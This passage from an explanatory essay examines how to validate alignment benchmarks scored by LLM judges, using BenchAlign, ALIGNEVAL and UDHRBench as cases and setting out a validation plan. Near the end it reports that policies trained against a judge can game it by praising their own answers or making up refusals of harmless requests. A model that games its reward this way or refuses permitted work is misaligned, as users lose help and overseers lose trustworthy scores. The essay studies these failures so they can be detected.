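The criteria may overlap simply because good models are good at everything. One set of models in the study ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and almost any two sensible criteria would rank those models similarly. When the judge scored each criterion separately, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of models barely changed, as expected if the models differed that much in ability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) also found that 37 alignment behaviours, including honesty and resistance to manipulation,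 shared one general factor.

A fairer test controls for overall quality and compares judges with people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 12 judges scoring student essays. The judges showed halo, a general impression that spills over into scores on separate criteria, but so did trained human raters. On the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two humans. Scoring each criterion in a separate call halved the judges' halo. Marking essays differs from comparing chatbots, but the result weakens the case that overlapping scores are a special defect of LLM judges.

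*When Judgment Becomes Noise* also reports a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.9 or higher for correctness, completeness and style. Alpha is high when scores on different questions rise and fall together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why a high alpha is little evidence of a good judge. On a set of short science answers, the yes-or-no version of alpha was 0.522 for a judge that misgraded 4.7% of items and 0.523 for the error-free answer key. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality. A set of models that spans OPT-125M to GPT-4 would probably produce a high alpha with almost any competent judge.

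Averaging reduces random noise, so the 99.8% is less suspicious than it looks. If the unexplained part of each verdict is random, with a standard deviation of one point, its average over 500 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.04 points. A ranking can therefore be reliable even when single verdicts are noisy, unless the unexplained part is a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident phrasing.

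The study shows that a publisher can't cite the rubric as proof of what the overall score measures, or treat the five criterion scores as independent measurements. It doesn't establish that the rankings are mostly noise.

### Three ways to anchor a benchmark

Publishers can also tie a benchmark to something outside the judge's rubric, such as a set of preferences, a model's skill as a judge or a written standard. The table compares one example of each.

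| Benchmark | Source of the labels | What the team checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| BenchAlign | Reward models | The same reward models' rankings of other language models |
| ALIGNEVAL | GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Human votes on Chatbot Arena |
| UDHRBench | Two of its authors | Each other's labels |

BenchAlign, the method that Gutierrez and colleagues propose, keeps the questions of existing benchmarks but changes how much each one counts. Model $i$ gets the score

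$$s_i=\sum_m w_m x_{i,m}$$

where $x_{i,m}$ is its result on question $m$ and $w_m$ is the question's weight. Training chooses weights that put models in the same order as a given set of preferences. The team used 21,065 questions on subjects such as maths, science and logic, learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and then ranked larger ones. For one measure of helpfulness, the correlation with the target ranking rose from 0.15 with equal weights to 0.71. For another it rose only from 0.04 to 0.33.

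Reward models rather than people supplied the target rankings in this experiment, and GPT-4 had labelled the data behind the honesty rankings. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reproduce another model's preferences. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may not capture the variety of human preferences, and that the method requires a reliable ranking to begin with, which makes the need for a new benchmark unclear.

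Coverage is a deeper problem. A maths question may get a large weight because models that answer it correctly also tend to be honest, but it doesn't test honesty. A developer could raise the "honesty" score by training a model on maths. The formula also allows negative weights, so a model might score higher by getting a question wrong.

ALIGNEVAL ranks models by how well they judge other models' answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, first had GPT-4o assess 15 models on both the answers they wrote and their judgments of answers. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This figure excludes the half of the comparisons on which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. With those included, the correlation was 0.79. The finished benchmark contains 2,671 pairs of answers with GPT-4o's or Claude's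 verdicts, and a model scores well by agreeing with those verdicts.

Unlike BenchAlign's, this validation used human votes. Across 23 models, ALIGNEVAL's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 0.86 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.89 with Claude's. But IFEval, which uses software to check whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, reached 0.92 on its own. Averaging the ranks from ALIGNEVAL and IFEval gave 0.95. With only 23 models, the 95% interval around 0.89 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.95, so these correlations are too uncertain to determine which benchmark is best. A high correlation is also weak evidence that a benchmark measures alignment, since IFEval has one and obeying a word limit isn't the same thing as alignment.

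Each version of ALIGNEVAL also favoured models from its labeller's family. The GPT-4o version ranked an earlier GPT-4o second, and the Claude version ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a model's rank by training it to judge, without improving its answers.

The third approach starts from a written standard. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about the 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and put them to four chatbots. Two of the researchers then labelled the 4,496 responses. One question asked whether a state should accept a death-row prisoner who volunteers for medical experiments. ChatGPT said yes because the prisoner had consented. The researchers marked this as misaligned, on the grounds that consent can't legitimise a practice that human rights law prohibits. Many members of the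 public might prefer ChatGPT's answer. Researchers who label responses against a written standard can overrule that preference openly, and anyone who disagrees can dispute the label by citing the text.

These labels come from people rather than another model, but the same two people wrote the questions. They agreed on 82% of the 270 responses they both labelled, with a weighted kappa of 0.80. This shows that they share an interpretation of the Declaration, but other human rights experts might interpret it differently. Four of the five authors also work at the university that developed Fanar, one of the four chatbots. Labels from independent experts who didn't know which chatbot wrote each response would be a stronger check.

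The team also tried to automate the labelling, and the best automated judge matched the human labels with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.90. That test left out the responses that people had labelled partially aligned. When four judges had to classify 711 of those as either aligned or misaligned, the strictest labelled 38% aligned and the most lenient labelled 91% aligned. The choice of judge could therefore decide how a chatbot scores on the hardest cases.

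### Validating a "helpful and honest" benchmark

None of these three benchmarks went through full validation. A hypothetical benchmark can illustrate what that would take. An LLM judge compares models' answers to 1,000 prompts with a baseline's answers, and the publisher says that a higher score means a more helpful and honest assistant.

Quick checks of benchmarks are common. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers accepted a benchmark after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand to confirm, among other things, that the labels were right and that the prompts elicited the intended behaviour. This catches gross errors, but even if all 25 labels look right, up to 11% of the benchmark's labels could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

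A benchmark's publisher should define helpfulness and honesty separately, because a single score can rise when a model becomes more pleasant but less truthful. The more helpful of two answers could be the one that British adults who use chatbots would prefer after reading both carefully. A model could count as honest if it asserts nothing it would deny when asked neutrally. Only the definition of helpfulness needs to name a population, because honesty doesn't depend on what people prefer. Thomas and colleagues recommend a definition that an independent researcher could apply consistently, and find that it often helps to begin with examples of bad answers.

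Two teams could then label the same 200 answers using only the written definitions. If they agree little more often than chance, the benchmark has no definite target. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the quality is a single thing. If models that are honest about facts are often dishonest about their own mistakes, a single "honesty" score would be misleading however carefully people label the answers.

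The prompts should be a random sample of what this population asks chatbots, including long conversations. The benchmark's designers should keep another 1,000 prompts secret. Randomly invited members of the population should judge helpfulness, and subject specialists should check honesty. Reweighting can correct imbalances in age or region, but not in traits that nobody recorded.

Comparing a model's win rates on the public and secret prompts tests whether its published score generalises. With 1,000 prompts in each set, chance alone should rarely make the two rates differ by more than about 4.4 points. If a model wins 56% of comparisons on the public prompts and 48% on the secret ones, the published score doesn't generalise beyond the public set. Similarly, a second group of raters, recruited by a different route, would test whether the score generalises beyond the original raters.

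The publisher should check the judge's agreement with human raters separately for each subgroup and each model. The judge should match the raters in each group about as well as another member of that group does. If it falls clearly short for people over 65, the publisher can't claim to measure the preferences of all British adults, even if average agreement is high.

The publisher also needs human labels for each model. If those labels show that the judge overrates model A by five points and model B by one, then a published three-point lead for A means that A actually trails B by one point, and the uncorrected benchmark has failed to rank them correctly.

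The publisher should also compare the honesty score with a measure of honesty that doesn't use an LLM judge, and with a general knowledge exam. The models compared should have similar overall ability, so that strong models don't come first on everything. If the honesty score correlates more strongly with the exam than with the other honesty measure, it is probably measuring knowledge.

**Changing truth and style separately.** Thomas and colleagues call a deliberately worsened answer a controlled degradation. Because the researchers know what they changed, they know which version ought to win. Here they would write four versions of each answer, true or false and polished or plain, with the same length and the same number of claims. Specialists would confirm that the edits to the style left the facts alone. These invented results show the win rates that the judge might give on honesty:

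| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| True | 82% | 70% |
| False | 74% | 61% |

Making an answer true raises its score by 8.5 points on average, while polishing it adds 12.5, so a polished falsehood scores higher than a plain truth. Style should have almost no effect on an honesty score, so this result would refute the claim that the benchmark measures honesty. Style can legitimately affect helpfulness, so to test a helpfulness benchmark, the publisher should show people the same four versions and check whether polish affects the judge's scores more than theirs. Adding one, two and then four errors to an answer would also show how wrong it must be before the judge lowers its score.

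A benchmark's judge that passes every test on ordinary answers may still fail once a policy has learned its weaknesses, so the publisher should train several policies from different starting models, using the judge's score as the reward. The runs need to be long, because in the experiment that ended in made-up refusals, scores rose steeply only after 700 steps or more. The publisher should choose in advance which saved versions to examine, so that nobody can pick one that makes the judge look good.

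Someone should then read 100 randomly chosen responses from each version. If the score has risen because the policy praises its own answers or refuses harmless requests, the claim has failed and a larger study is unnecessary. Finding no such behavior is weaker evidence, because a behavior that appears in 3% of responses would be missing from about one in 20 random samples of 100.

People who had no part in building the benchmark should re-test it by comparing each trained policy with its starting model on the secret prompts, without knowing which is which. For helpfulness, the best judges come close to what Thomas and colleagues call a "gold" assessor, someone who knows the subject and actually had the question. For honesty, specialists need sources and enough time to check each claim. The publisher should also plant some convincing errors among the answers. If the specialists miss many of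 them, their approval can't be used to validate the benchmark.

Suppose the judge prefers the trained policy in 75% of comparisons. With 400 human comparisons, the margin of error is about five points. If people prefer the policy 52% of the time, the comparisons show no clear improvement, and the benchmark has failed as a guide to training. If they prefer it 62% of the time, the policy has improved, but by less than the judge's 75% suggests. The publisher could then say that a higher score means a better model, but not how much better.

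These votes still don't test whether the score predicts what users care about. To test this, the publisher could randomly assign each volunteer one of the two versions for a month, then ask whether the advice worked and whether they had discovered any false claims. If the higher-scoring version does no better in a study large enough to detect a worthwhile difference, the score doesn't predict those outcomes.

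A benchmark's publisher should register the tests and pass marks beforehand, then release every result, including the groups whose preferences the judge represented poorly, the edits it missed and the policies it scored too highly. The claim that the benchmark measures alignment loses its support if outsiders can't reproduce the ranking from the released data or if the report omits a registered test.

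Sunkavalli's study is a useful example to follow because it registered its hypotheses before collecting data, reported two that failed, and included the check that overturned its first result on halo. It also shows why a validation should name the exact version of the judge. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, the average severity of the scores changed, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes. A publisher can run a similar check whenever the judge's developer updates it, and withdraw the claim until someone has validated the new version.
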